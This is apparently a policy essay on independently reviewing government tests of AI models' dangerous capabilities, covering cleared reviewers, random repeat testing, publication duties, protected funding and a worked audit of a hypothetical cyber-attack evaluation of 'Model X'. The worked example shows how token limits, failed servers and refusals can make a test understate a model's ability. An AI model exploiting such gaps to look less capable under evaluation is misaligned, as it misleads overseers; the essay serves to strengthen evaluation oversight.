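A reviewer of classified tests needs a security clearance, and enough people probably have one. *What Are FFRDCs?*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, says that all of the institute's employees must get and keep a clearance. Ten national laboratories already belong to the TRAINS Taskforce. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a panel of technical advisers, inspects how the intelligence agencies use their most intrusive powers. The public can read the commissioner's annual report, except for its most sensitive parts. A reviewer of AI tests could likewise publish a short opinion on whether the testers tried hard enough and scored the results correctly, without describing the tasks.

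The public would have to take this opinion on trust. Hickok notes that drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits all involve some combination of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. Private review is weaker than that, but much better than no review. Governments can also end a reviewer's livelihood by withdrawing their security clearance, so the law should let reviewers challenge a withdrawal before someone independent.

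A second institute could repeat a sample of the tests. Suppose a government runs 20 tests a year and the second institute repeats four of them, chosen at random. If three of the 20 contain a serious fault, the sample has about a 51 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. If only one is faulty, the chance is 20 per cent. The testers wouldn't know in advance which tests the second institute would repeat, so they would have a reason to do all of them carefully. The second institute should always repeat the tests with the most serious consequences.

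Two scores from ten attempts each can differ widely by luck, so comparing them isn't enough. The second team would learn more by reading the first team's transcripts, using a different scaffold and trying to get further on the tasks the model failed.

Few people can do this work, and specialists who are reviewing tests can't run them at the same time. But the staff time needed is manageable, since two people spending two weeks on each of four tests would take 16 person-weeks in total. Institutes could lend each other reviewers, and both sides would probably learn something. They should change the pairings every few years, because reviewers can become dependent on a long-term partner. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends rotating private assessors of AI companies for the same reason.

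Access to the model may be the greater obstacle. The White House wants to test American models before Britain does, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unresolved whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the second team would have to be American or wait until the model is released. Even after release, a foreign team would need the developer's help to get a version with reduced safeguards.

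### A legal duty to publish

A legislature could require the testers to publish a summary within, say, 60 days of a model's public release. The summary would name the model, list the dangers tested, and give the broad result and the reviewer's opinion. The institute could withhold a detail only if the reviewer agreed that publishing it would help an attacker. This requirement would prevent most suppression of results, and it would prevent a testing body from stopping publication without explanation, as the US centre has done.

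Developers might respond by refusing tests while access remains voluntary. The delay until after release should reassure some of them, and a company that refused would have to explain why to its customers. A government could avoid the problem by making access compulsory as well. A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would combine security testing with transparency rules and independent audits, according to Tech Policy Press. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.

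A duty to publish doesn't help if officials weaken a finding before it gets into the summary, so staff who see this happen need a way to report it. Koivula and Tlaie call for a protected channel through which private assessors can report attempts to interfere, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Government testers need the same protection from their own superiors, and an auditor who answers to the legislature would be the natural person to receive their reports.

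### Protected funding and fixed terms

A reviewer whose budget depends on the people under review won't stay independent for long. One example is the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which has overseen weapons testing for more than four decades. On 27 May 2025, the secretary of defense ordered it to cut staff and immediately eliminate work that was redundant or not required by statute (GAO, 2026). Some of the remaining staff worried that the armed services could avoid certain tests by using a faster route for buying weapons.

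Congress asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its testing, but the office still hadn't done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The reorganisation order partly targeted work that the law didn't require. A law creating a reviewer for AI tests should list the reviewer's duties in detail and set a minimum budget, because anything it leaves out will be easy to cut.

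The money could also come from industry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading AI company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no company could reward an assessor for leniency. Their plan covers assessments of companies, but a small share of the fund could pay for reviews of government tests. Neither the testing body nor its department could then cut off the reviewer's money.

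A fixed term is supposed to let a director deliver bad news without losing the job, but it may no longer protect the head of a US executive agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have put new constraints on agencies' independence. One case it cites is *Slaughter*, about the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. This is another reason to put the reviewer under Congress, where the head of GAO serves a 15-year term. Britain could copy its Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the public finances. Its leaders serve five-year terms, and the government needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss them.

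### A review of one cyber evaluation

Suppose a government institute tests an unreleased model, "Model X", on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The threshold is one complete attack in ten attempts. Model X fails all ten, and the institute reports that it "does not exceed" the threshold. Two reviewers with clearance have three days before the release. The table shows what they would ask for and what they would find.

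| Request | What the reviewers find | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The registered plan, with any changes | The threshold stayed the same, but the plan allowed only 20 million tokens per attempt | Serious doubt, since no model had finished a similar range with under 30 million |
| The exact version of the model | The institute tested the final version | None. An early snapshot would have limited the finding to that snapshot |
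| All ten transcripts | X refused to continue in two attempts | Those two attempts don't measure its ability |
| Proof that the attack was possible in every attempt | A login server had failed in three others | Those three don't count either |
| The token log | Four of the remaining five attempts hit the limit while X was still making progress | They show that X ran out of tokens |
| The written reasons for the threshold | Outside specialists reviewed and supported it | None. With no reasons on file, even a sound score would be hard to interpret |
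| Draft reports and comments on them | A manager deleted the word "provisional" from the summary | The institute has to restore it |
| The risk assessment and network records | Nothing left the test network | None. A breach would have stopped further runs |

Ten valid failures would have meant that X's true success rate was no higher than about 26 per cent. But only one attempt ended because X had no approaches left to try, and a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95 per cent. The reviewers therefore change the verdict to "undetermined". They can do this within three days because they only have to read records.

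They then ask for ten new attempts with a working server, no refusals and a limit of 100 million tokens. These would cost about $4,300, based on the median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra's attempts on the harder Zero Energy range. X completes the attack twice, which meets the registered threshold, so the verdict becomes "exceeds", although its true success rate could be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. If a reviewer had read the plan before the model arrived, the institute could have raised the token limit at the start.

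The reviewers would have confirmed the original verdict if the server had worked in all ten attempts and X had never refused and had stopped making progress long before running out of tokens. Even then, they would have added that X's true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent, and that someone with a better scaffold might get better results than the institute did.
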